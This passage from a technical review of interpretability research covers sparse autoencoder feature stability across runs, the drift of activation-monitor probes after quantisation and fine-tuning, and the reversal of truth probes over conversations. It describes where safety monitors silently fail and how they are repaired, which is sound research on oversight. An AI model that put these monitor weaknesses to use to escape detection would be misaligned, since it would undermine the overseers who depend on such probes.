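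They also disagree with Paulo and Belrose about ReLU SAEs, which scored only 0.47 in their Pythia experiment. Many elements in those SAEs were almost never active, which probably reversed the ranking by lowering the average over the whole dictionary.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* shows in the most detail which elements reappear. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using one billion tokens. Each SAE had 16,384 elements, with 64 active per token. On average, an element reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few elements were close to this average. About half were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

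A language model's descriptions of unstable elements mostly concerned spelling, such as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words". Stable elements more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions. GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable elements with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions.

To compare the importance of stable and unstable elements, the researchers set randomly chosen elements of each kind to zero and measured the damage. They removed four unstable elements for every stable one because unstable elements were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the unstable elements hardly changed the reconstruction and made GPT-2's next-token predictions only slightly worse. Removing the smaller number of stable elements did much more damage. The test averages over all tokens, so an unstable element could still matter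 on the few texts where it is active.

Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones, which description scores often don't. The group of stable features almost disappeared in a GPT-2 with random weights.

The effect of width was less clear than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Making the dictionary four times wider reduced the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

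### The same plane with different axes

An element can fail to reappear even though every run has found the part of activation space it belongs to. Suppose some activations lie in a plane and point in every direction within it equally often. Code entries can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three elements to cover the plane. One run might learn three directions 120° apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87).

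Another might learn the same three rotated by 60°:

(0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0), (0.5, −0.87).

In the first dictionary, the activation (0.87, 0.5) is 1.15 times the first element plus 0.58 times the second. In the other, it is 1.15 times the first element plus 0.58 times the third. Both sums are exact apart from rounding, and the coefficients add up to 1.73 in each. The two dictionaries are equally good over all the directions in the plane, so training doesn't favor either. No element of one has a cosine above 0.5 with any element of the other, so a matching test would find no shared elements, even though both dictionaries describe the same plane.

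Some data make the axes identifiable. If the activations lay only along the first three directions, the first dictionary would need a single entry of 1 to represent (1, 0), while the second would need two entries. The sparsity penalty would then select the first dictionary.

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem with a general version of this condition. If no activation can be written in two ways with at most k active elements, then dictionaries that perfectly reconstruct sufficiently varied data are the same except for the order and scale of their elements. Three or more directions in one plane violate the condition if two can be active at once, because each is a combination of two others.

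*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested whether this could produce unstable elements by generating artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 directions in nearly every run. Elements for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane itself better than chance.

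In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable elements accounted for another run's unstable elements nearly as well as for the first run's own. This is weaker evidence than a shared plane would be, because the unstable elements had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. The researchers say that rotation within a shared subspace may not explain every unstable element.

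### Splitting, absorption and poor codes

The four-element dictionaries show another reason runs can differ. In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces a general element with several more specific ones, such as "dog" and "Dog" in place of a single element for both. If the SAE doesn't have room for every split, different runs can make different splits. Each split can also lead to absorption, as happened to the "capital" element in the first section.

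Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of disagreement between runs. Absorption tends to increase with longer training and with fewer active elements, but in their experiments both changes made runs agree more. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test was designed for a different part of the network.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Beyond SAEs* that the encoder is the problem. An ordinary SAE computes each code in one quick pass, and the result is usually worse than the best code for the current dictionary. Training then adjusts the dictionary to fit these poor codes. On artificial activations with 3,072 known directions, a ReLU SAE found the directions almost perfectly, but its code entries had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Solving for the best code for each activation raised the correlation to 0.98.

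Larger dictionaries recovered the true directions even less well. With 12,288 equally common directions, a TopK SAE's elements had an average cosine of 0.18 with the true ones, close to what random directions would give. Recovery also fell when some features were much rarer than others. Choi and colleagues suggest that such differences explain why earlier experiments on artificial data reached opposite conclusions.

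### How much data an autoencoder needs

The number of activations needed to train an SAE depends on the goal. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Five million tokens were enough for reconstructions nearly as good as those from 500 million. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the dictionary elements strictly matched those of the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

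More data didn't consistently reduce absorption or produce elements that were easier to describe. In several settings, the SAEs trained on less data had better description scores. Selecting the most varied activations usually improved the descriptions, but a random sample preserved the reconstruction better.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on more and more data converge on the same elements if there is a unique best dictionary and training finds it. More data can't help with the rotated plane, because both dictionaries remain equally good. This fits the results on GPT-2, where the share of unstable elements fell at first and then levelled off at about 8% as the training budget grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens.

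### Predicting stability from one run

Measuring stability normally requires training several SAEs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues tried to predict it from a single SAE in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70M and called an element stable if it had a match in both other runs. After one billion tokens, SAEs with 64 active elements per token had 64% stable elements, and those with 128 had 56%. With 256 active, only 3% were stable, partly because most elements had stopped activating.

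The best single predictor of stability was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between an element and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It separated stable from unstable elements with an AUC of 0.82. Activation frequency alone reached 0.61, and a classifier using six statistics from a single run reached 0.87. The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, worse than guessing, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model, which raised the score to 0.77.

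Crowded elements were more stable, although they had expected the opposite because a crowded region seemed to leave more room for rotation. This may be because a crowded region contains some direction close enough to pass the threshold in every run, whether or not it is the same feature. To check this, they compared when matched elements were active. The median correlation between activations was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for second-best matches, so the matches seem to be genuine.

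Lim and colleagues present this as evidence against the subspace account. But the check covers only elements that had a match, and the subspace account is mainly about those that didn't, so the finding and the account could both be right.

Their runs also processed the data in the same order, as did Paulo and Belrose's runs and the 96 runs on GPT-2. The shared order probably makes the dictionaries more alike, so completely independent runs may agree less than these did.

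### Making runs agree

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restricted the directions an SAE's elements can take by requiring each element to be a weighted average of real activations, plus a small correction. To reduce computation, they grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and averaged the cluster centres instead. On DINOv2, an image model, the average cosine similarity between runs was 0.93 for the archetypal SAE and 0.54 for a TopK SAE, and both explained about 89% of the variance. The archetypal SAE's elements also identified individual objects in artificial collages more accurately.

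Some of this agreement may come from initialisation. The published pseudocode starts every dictionary element at a cluster centre, so runs with the same centres begin with the same dictionary. The method also hasn't transferred easily to text. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tried it on language-model activations and couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

A simpler method is to penalize the size of the SAE's weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that this raised the share of active elements found in all three runs from under 2% to about 35% on Pythia-70M. But about 90% of the elements collapsed, leaving 1,699 of 16,384. The number of shared elements therefore rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

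The baseline was also unusually low. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of active elements had a decoder match above 0.7, compared with about 50% with it. Lim and colleagues reached 64% on the same layer of the same model with no penalty and a dictionary half the size. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by making the dictionary smaller, but they didn't compare it with a dictionary that was small from the start.

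They report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without. However, they tested only elements with a usable description, and 115 of the 300 they sampled from the penalised SAE had none. If those count as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate falls to 8.0%.

In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers pooled the elements of SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable elements than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed the activations about as well. It did slightly better on probing and description tests and slightly worse on two tests of targeted edits. The main drawback of pooling, which Barez and colleagues also note, is having to train several SAEs instead of one. Some elements became less reproducible again during the final training,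 possibly because they were moving towards directions that help reconstruction but differ from run to run.

Choi and colleagues replace the encoder with an optimisation that finds the best code for each activation during training. They also penalise elements that are active together and point in similar directions. Their method recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real image and language models, agreement between dictionaries was 17.6% higher than the average of six other kinds of SAE. Training requires more computation because each code takes many optimisation steps instead of one pass through an encoder.

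The easiest way to get stable features is to use a ReLU SAE with a sparsity penalty. On GPT-2, 81% of its elements were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active elements.

### Do useful features have to be unique?

Like Williams and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a practical way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model actually uses. Song and colleagues reply that even a practical decomposition is more useful if it is stable. They argue that other researchers can't easily check or extend an explanation if parts of it disappear when someone retrains the SAE.

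Some claims about an element don't require it to appear in other runs. If a researcher steers a model with one element and measures the effect, the result holds for that direction even if no other run finds it. Many elements found in only one run are also easy to interpret. For example, one element in Paulo and Belrose's experiments responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, though the element paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it.

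A search of the second run alone would probably have missed this feature. Searching a single run is most likely to miss rare features, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare but dangerous behavior in a model. Searching several runs reduces this risk.

Runs that agree can still all miss the same feature. In the toy network, every run limited to three dictionary elements could learn the same three, none of which represents "pet".

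## Do probes keep working after the model is trained further?

A probe fitted to a language model often becomes less accurate when developers train the model further, even if the model still contains the information the probe was fitted to detect. In one large test, nearly half of the frozen probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC after the model was fine-tuned on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Refitting the probes usually restored their performance, and so did a correction that needs no labels. Some probes survive much longer training, particularly those that read the input tokens rather than the position where the model forms its answer.

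### Three ways for a frozen probe to fail

Suppose a probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the activations in each class form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Suppose also that the clouds' centres are d′ apart. The best direction for the probe is then along the line through the two centres.

Further training may turn this line by an angle θ while the frozen probe keeps its old direction. Along the probe's direction, the centres are then only d′ cos θ apart. The score of a random harmful request minus that of a random harmless one has a mean of d′ cos θ and a standard deviation of √2, so

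AUC = Φ(d′ cos θ/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d′ = 3, the AUC starts at 0.98. It is still 0.97 after a rotation of 30°, but falls to 0.86 at 60° and 0.5 at 90°. A refitted probe gets back to 0.98, because the clouds are as far apart as before.

Translation moves both clouds by the same amount, so every score changes equally. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the probe's threshold is now in the wrong place. In this example, a threshold halfway between the centres classifies 93% of requests correctly if the classes are equally common. If both clouds move by 1.5 towards the harmful side, half of the harmless requests trigger the probe, and accuracy drops to 75%. Moving the threshold by 1.5 in the same direction restores accuracy to 93%.

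The model loses information when the activations for the two classes move closer together. If d′ falls to 1, no linear probe, even a refitted one, can reach an AUC above 0.76.

Comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one therefore helps distinguish a rotated feature from a lost one. Most of the studies below report only AUC, which can't detect translation.

### Quantised and fine-tuned models

Some developers use probes as monitors, which check a deployed model's activations for signs of trouble. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether such monitors keep working after routine updates. Duan fitted linear probes to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether a request is harmful, contains personal information, involves high stakes, or is really unsafe rather than only looking unsafe (the refusal monitor). Each probe read the activations at the last token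 of the prompt in one of six layers. Duan then froze the probes and tested them on up to 12 updated versions of each model.

Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven used LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix W as it is and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA.

B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, as in these experiments, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. QLoRA does the same on a quantised model.

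The table covers all 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | Lost at least 0.05 | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

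The share of combinations in which the AUC fell by at least 0.05 also varied widely by property. It was 57% for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These rates include the quantised models, which account for only 16 of the 768 drops of that size. On the fine-tuned models alone, the rate for personal information was therefore between 82% and 86%.

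Duan suggests that personal information is a fine-grained property, represented in directions along which activations vary little, so fine-tuning displaces it easily. One of the three LoRA datasets also trained the models to remove personal information from text, which probably contributed.

AUC understates the damage to a monitor that must keep false alarms rare. The high-stakes monitor's AUC fell by a median of only 0.014, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of high-stakes requests it caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

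Duan refitted the probes in 42 combinations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Most of the information was still in the model, but the frozen probes were using the wrong direction to extract it.

The 2,520 combinations are far from independent. They come from two models and only four fine-tuning runs on each, because the merged adapters repeat the LoRA runs. The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is too large for this to matter much, but the exact rates may not hold for other models or datasets.

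Developers can partly predict which probes will fail after an update. Duan trained a predictor that uses facts available before the update, such as the probe's original accuracy and the layout of the old activations. For a type of update it had not seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUC, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a new language model, the predictor was hardly better than the table (0.67 against 0.64). Such predictions can help developers decide which monitors to check first, but the monitors still need to be checked.

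### Repairing a probe without labels

Refitting requires labelled examples, which may be expensive or private. Duan also tried using unlabelled prompts to convert the new activations back into the old ones. Running the same prompts through both versions of the model gives pairs of old activations h and new activations h′. The researcher then looks for a matrix A that makes Ah′ close to h, most simply by minimising the sum of ‖Ah′ − h‖² over the prompts, and applies the frozen probe to Ah′.

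In the toy network from the first section, further training swapped the first two positions, so "dog" changed from (2, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0) and "cat" did the reverse. Running "dog", "cat" and "Tree" through both versions is enough to find A, which swaps the positions back. The old "dog" probe then works again, without anyone having to label the words.

Duan tested this on 216 combinations. In 105 of them the probe had not lost enough to need repair, and the map repaired all of the other 111. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. This standard was lenient, but the typical results were much better. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, as expected.

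The method requires developers to keep the old model, or at least its activations on a set of prompts, and to fit a new map for every layer and update. The prompts also have to cover the relevant directions. If none of the toy prompts had mentioned cats, nothing would determine where A should send the new "cat" activation. For activations with 4,096 numbers, determining A takes at least 4,096 prompts unless A is further restricted.

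A successful map also doesn't show that the new model still uses the feature, because it estimates what the old model would have represented. If fine-tuning teaches a model to treat some requests as harmless, the repaired probe may still classify them as harmful.

### Larger drift and lost information

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found much more drift in models that were still training. Frozen probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift), again fitted to unlabelled pairs, restored their performance in all nine cases. A map that could only rotate the activations corrected about half of the drift. Correcting the rest required stretching or squeezing the activations along about 16 to 64 directions, so the angle formula above is a simplification. Duan's LoRA updates may cause less drift because they are low-rank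 additions to a finished model, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

Dingeto also produced a case where refitting the probes doesn't restore their accuracy. An extra training objective pulled each activation towards a reconstruction made from a short text description of it. This erased details the descriptions had left out, and even newly fitted probes were less accurate. The model predicted text as well as before, so monitoring its loss would not have revealed the problem.

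Dingeto trained small linear classifiers together with the model to keep chosen content readable. In Pythia-160M, newly trained probes detected 64 chosen words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without this joint training, and the prediction loss rose by only about 0.01. Joint training keeps the information available to a new probe, but the direction that encodes it can still change, so an old probe may stop working.

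Ravulapalli and Chadha also used their prompts about names and tasks to test probes on checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B from reinforcement learning with a coding reward. The accuracy of a probe fitted on the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the drop. The rest could be because the model lost information or because the information became harder for a linear probe to read. The evidence that information was lost is weak, because refitted probes showed no clear trend in another analysis of the same training run.

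Fine-tuning can also make information easier for probes to read. In OLMo-2-7B, probe accuracy on the names and tasks rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

A probe's AUC can also fall because the model now represents something else. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on synthetic documents set in an invented reality. They had fitted truth probes to the original models using unrelated factual statements, and they applied these probes to statements that various entities exist. On Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUC for separating real entities from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. But the fine-tuned model also gave Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. If a model starts to represent fictional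 companies as real, a probe that detects this correctly will score worse against the true labels.

This can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.3-70B also became much worse at distinguishing real from fictional entities in its answers, yet the AUC of its frozen probes fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

### Probes that keep working

Some probes keep working through most of pretraining. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to early checkpoints and used them to predict which benchmark questions later checkpoints would answer correctly. Each probe was a small transformer that read the activations of every layer. A probe fitted to OLMo-3-7B at step 200,000 had an AUC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final one, more than a million steps later. For a probe fitted to Apertus-8B at step 400,000, the AUC fell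 from 0.78 to 0.74 over the next 2.2 million steps.

These results are less surprising than they look, because every checkpoint gets the same questions and a question that is hard for one checkpoint is often hard for the next. A probe can therefore do well by recognising hard questions. In a test that supports this explanation, adding noise to the model's weights reduced its average score from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe predicted 0.46 and its AUC hardly changed. Linear probes barely did better than guessing even on the checkpoint they were trained on, with an average AUC of 0.58. The study is therefore good evidence that something in the activations is stable across checkpoints, but it doesn't provide good evidence that any single direction is stable.

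In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested linear probes more directly, using six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and the assistants made from them by post-training. The probes classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. Laubrock fitted the probes to one version of each model, tested them on the other, and measured the drop in d′, calculated from the AUC.

When the probes read the tokens of the text itself, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 in every layer. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. For comparison, the 60° rotation in the earlier example lowers d′ from 3 to 1.5.

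Many of the probes on text tokens scored the highest d′ the test could measure, which can hide a small loss. On short chat messages, where the probes were further from that limit, the largest loss was still only 0.16. Laubrock also standardised each model's activations separately. This removes any shift in the mean activations between models, so a frozen probe with a fixed threshold could do worse without this step.

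Probe position may help explain Duan's results, since those probes also read the last token of the prompt. In a small additional test, Duan's probes on the model's response lost more AUC than those on the prompt (0.082 versus 0.030).

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also carry over from base to chat models. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues applied SAEs trained on base models to their chat versions. Laubrock cites their work as evidence that representations from pretraining largely transfer. But an SAE from the base model has no element for a feature that appears only during fine-tuning. According to research that Laubrock reviews, much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of each turn. An old SAE is therefore more likely to miss new features there than in the user's text.

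### When should drift be small?

Frozen probes should keep working if fine-tuning stays close to the lazy regime. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to describe language model fine-tuning in these terms. If the new task needs only a different combination of existing features, those features should drift little.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, found that this may hold only for a while. They pretrained transformers on the random hierarchy model described earlier, with six synonyms per symbol, then fine-tuned them on data that used only three of the six. The models quickly stopped producing the deleted synonyms, but still represented deleted and permitted synonyms almost identically and could use the deleted ones as context for predictions. Both declined only after orders of magnitude more training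 steps.

The time to suppress the deleted synonyms in the output was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time for the representations to change was proportional to 1/η². The difference can be explained by how Adam, a common training algorithm, changes each weight by roughly η per step. Over t steps, a weight moves by about ηt if the steps keep the same sign, but only about η√t if their signs are random, because the steps mostly cancel. With η = 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes about 100 steps of the same sign or 10,000 steps of random sign. Halving the learning rate raises these numbers to 200 and 40,000.

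Luo and colleagues conclude that the representations decay because of random noise in the updates, not because the fine-tuning task suppresses them. To test this, they changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already improbable, and the representations decayed just as before. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay, while strong enough weight decay sped it up.

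In natural language, the model's output and its representations changed closer together in time. Within 100 steps of fine-tuning only on English, a model pretrained on English and French text could no longer write French well. Its representations of French began to deteriorate after about 100 steps.

Two things limit what this implies for frozen probes. The main measure compares activations within a single checkpoint, so it would miss a rotation that moved all the synonyms together. The kernel account is also incomplete, because when Luo and colleagues replaced the transformer with its linear approximation, the timing matched only for the lowest-level rules.

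The results suggest that drift should be smallest after a short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate, on a task that existing features can support. Penalizing movement away from the old weights should reduce drift further.

### Reading angles instead of positions

Fine-tuning on very little data can damage a probe. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fitted probes that detect unsafe requests in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then trained the models to refuse such requests using only 256 or 512 examples. The probes' AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.10. Duan's experiments included one of these models and fitted refusal probes to the same dataset, but those probes were the most stable of the four kinds. The ranking of probes by stability therefore seems to depend on the details of the fine-tuning.

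Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes more durable by changing what they read. They chose a fixed set of k example prompts, called anchors, with activations a₁ to aₖ. A relative representation replaces the activation h with its angles to the anchors:

r = (angle between h and a₁, …, angle between h and aₖ).

If training rotates all activations in the same way, these angles don't change, as long as the researcher recomputes the anchors' activations on the new model. In the toy network, "Dog" is 27° from "dog", 90° from "cat" and 63° from "Tree" before and after the swap. With the old anchor activations, "Dog" would be 90° from "dog" and 27° from "cat" after the swap.

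The researchers applied this to single layers and to the activations of all six layers joined together. The table shows the range of AUC losses across four fine-tuning settings.

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, single layer | 0.080–0.098 | 0.048–0.081 |
| Angles, single layer, old anchors | 0.040–0.074 | 0.065–0.130 |
| Angles, single layer, recomputed anchors | 0.026–0.076 | 0.033–0.067 |
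| Angles, six layers joined, old anchors | 0.033–0.042 | 0.001–0.012 |
| Angles, six layers joined, recomputed anchors | 0.032–0.065 | 0.002–0.015 |

Angles across six layers held up best, and much of the benefit may come from combining layers. On the larger model, single-layer angles with old anchors lost more than ordinary probes in all four settings. An ordinary probe on all six layers would be a fairer comparison, but the ordinary probes in this test each used only one. The six-layer angles apparently don't work by cancelling a rotation. If they did, recomputing the anchors should have helped, but for the joined layers it mostly made no difference or made things worse. With old anchors, the probe needs no new data from the updated model, which is a practical advantage over Duan's map.

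Relative representations also let a probe be transferred between separately trained models, even if their activations have different lengths. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUC in each group of tasks. The method can fail even when the receiving model contains the information. A transferred probe for whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct had an AUC of 0.52 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, while a probe fitted to that model reached 0.79.

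## Does a direction keep its meaning within one conversation?

A direction's meaning can change during a conversation even though the model's weights stay fixed. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe for factual answers kept working on general science questions during two conversations but reversed on questions about the topics being discussed. The probe was probably following, at least in part, the role the model was playing. Context also causes problems for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which treat each token as unrelated to the ones before it.

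### Measuring a reversal

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test of factuality from yes-or-no questions. They had a language model write the questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, which prevents a probe from succeeding by detecting "yes". They filled in both answers to every question and read Gemma's activation at the answer token, which shows how Gemma represents even an answer it wouldn't have given. They then fitted a linear probe to separate factual from non-factual answers, using generic questions that no conversation should affect.

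They summarise the probe's performance with a margin,

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ is the other one. The table uses invented scores for two questions, with "No" as the factual answer to both.

| Question | When | Score for "No" | Score for "Yes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | before | 3 | −2 | 5 |
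| Do you experience qualia? | before | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | after | 2.5 | −2 | 4.5 |
| Do you experience qualia? | after | −1.5 | 1 | −2.5 |

The margin falls from 8 to 2 but stays positive, so it doesn't show the reversal on the second question. Lampinen and colleagues therefore calculate separate margins for generic questions and for questions about the conversation's topic. Like AUC, the margin can't detect translation.

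### Opposite day

The first probe was trained only on questions with no conversation before them. Lampinen and colleagues tested it after a three-turn prompt in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model answers two questions wrongly, such as by agreeing that the Earth is larger than the sun. On new science questions, the gap between factual and non-factual answers shrank after the announcement and reversed after the two wrong answers. The gap also reversed for a probe for ethical answers, and both results held for another model, Qwen3 14B.

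The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day questions, all labelled according to the facts, and then used the retrained probe in their main experiments.

### Two conversations and an argument

They next replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's margin on generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but its margin on questions about the conversation's topic became negative in both. The accuracy of the model's own answers changed in a similar way.

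| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The researchers got a similar result when they had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, using nearly the same user messages, so the reversal didn't depend on replaying someone else's words.

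In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. The chakras reversal was also partly undone after one more exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier answers. The margin on those questions moved most of the way back to zero but stayed negative.

Fiction had much less effect than the conversations. Gemma's margin hardly changed after it had "written" a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a conscious language model with Gemma's name. The reversal was weaker in the smaller 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change.

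These results come from a small number of conversations, and the "factual" answers about consciousness are open to dispute. The questions about chakras are less ambiguous, so their results are better evidence.

### Steering late in a conversation

The probe reads activations after the answer has appeared, so it can't show what caused the answer. For steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction at the token just before the answer. Adding this direction made the model more likely to say "yes" to the chakras questions when there was no earlier context, but less likely after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, it had similar effects before and after the conversation, so steering that works after one long conversation may fail after another.

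Steering can also get worse over a conversation without the direction changing its meaning. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts over 20 turns. With one standard method, the share of replies that were both fluent and about the concept fell from 36% to 10% because the model kept repeating itself. With the paper's own method, the share fell only from 93% to 80%, and the replies stayed on the concept. Weaker steering is therefore poor evidence that a direction has changed its meaning. However, repetition doesn't explain the chakras result, because that result concerns a single yes-or-no answer.

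### Did the model's idea of truth change?

Lampinen and colleagues' probe may have reversed because the model now represented different statements as true, because the probe tracked what the model's current role would say, or because it had never separated truth from other properties that usually accompany it. The last two explanations overlap, since what a role would say is one such property.

In the argument experiment, the scores switched with the speaker, which is hard to explain by a lasting change in what the model represents as true. Lampinen and colleagues favor the role-playing explanation for this reason. Their retraining doesn't rule out a flawed probe, because a probe can learn to handle opposite day and still produce scores that change with the role in other contexts.

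Role-playing doesn't always change a truth probe's scores much, though. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B to play historical characters such as Darwin. The models answered in character, but the probes scored the characters' false beliefs, such as the existence of an aether that carries light, only slightly higher than other false statements on the same topics. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes might track something like plausibility instead of belief.

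*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that probes confuse truth with other properties. In one test, the instruction is to give the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes tended to score the false answers as more truthful.

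They then trained a new probe on simple facts and on questions where the prompt told the model to answer wrongly. They tested it on 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. In the first version of the test, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false answers followed a character prompt, so a probe could tell them apart by the prompt alone. In a stricter version, true and false answers followed the same character prompt. The table gives AUCs for Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues used.

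| Probe trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.000 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.035 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.885 | 0.934 | 0.989 |
| Simple facts plus ordered wrong answers | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

The new probe's training data was designed to help it pass the bracket test but contained no characters, so the character results are more informative. The probe's lowest score with the same character prompt was 0.693, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books, so it never reversed on any character.

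These results suggest that Gemma can play a role and still represent which statements are true outside it, and that Lampinen and colleagues' probe mixed truth within the role with truth outside it. This is still uncertain, because von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, and Lampinen and colleagues' retrained probe reversed even though it was also trained on deliberately wrong answers. The length of the conversation or the token each probe reads could explain the difference. The new probe reads the end-of-turn token. On Llama, moving an older probe to that token from the last token of the statement raised its AUC from 0.628 to 0.900. Running the new probe on the chakras conversation would help separate these explanations.

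### When a probe should respond to context

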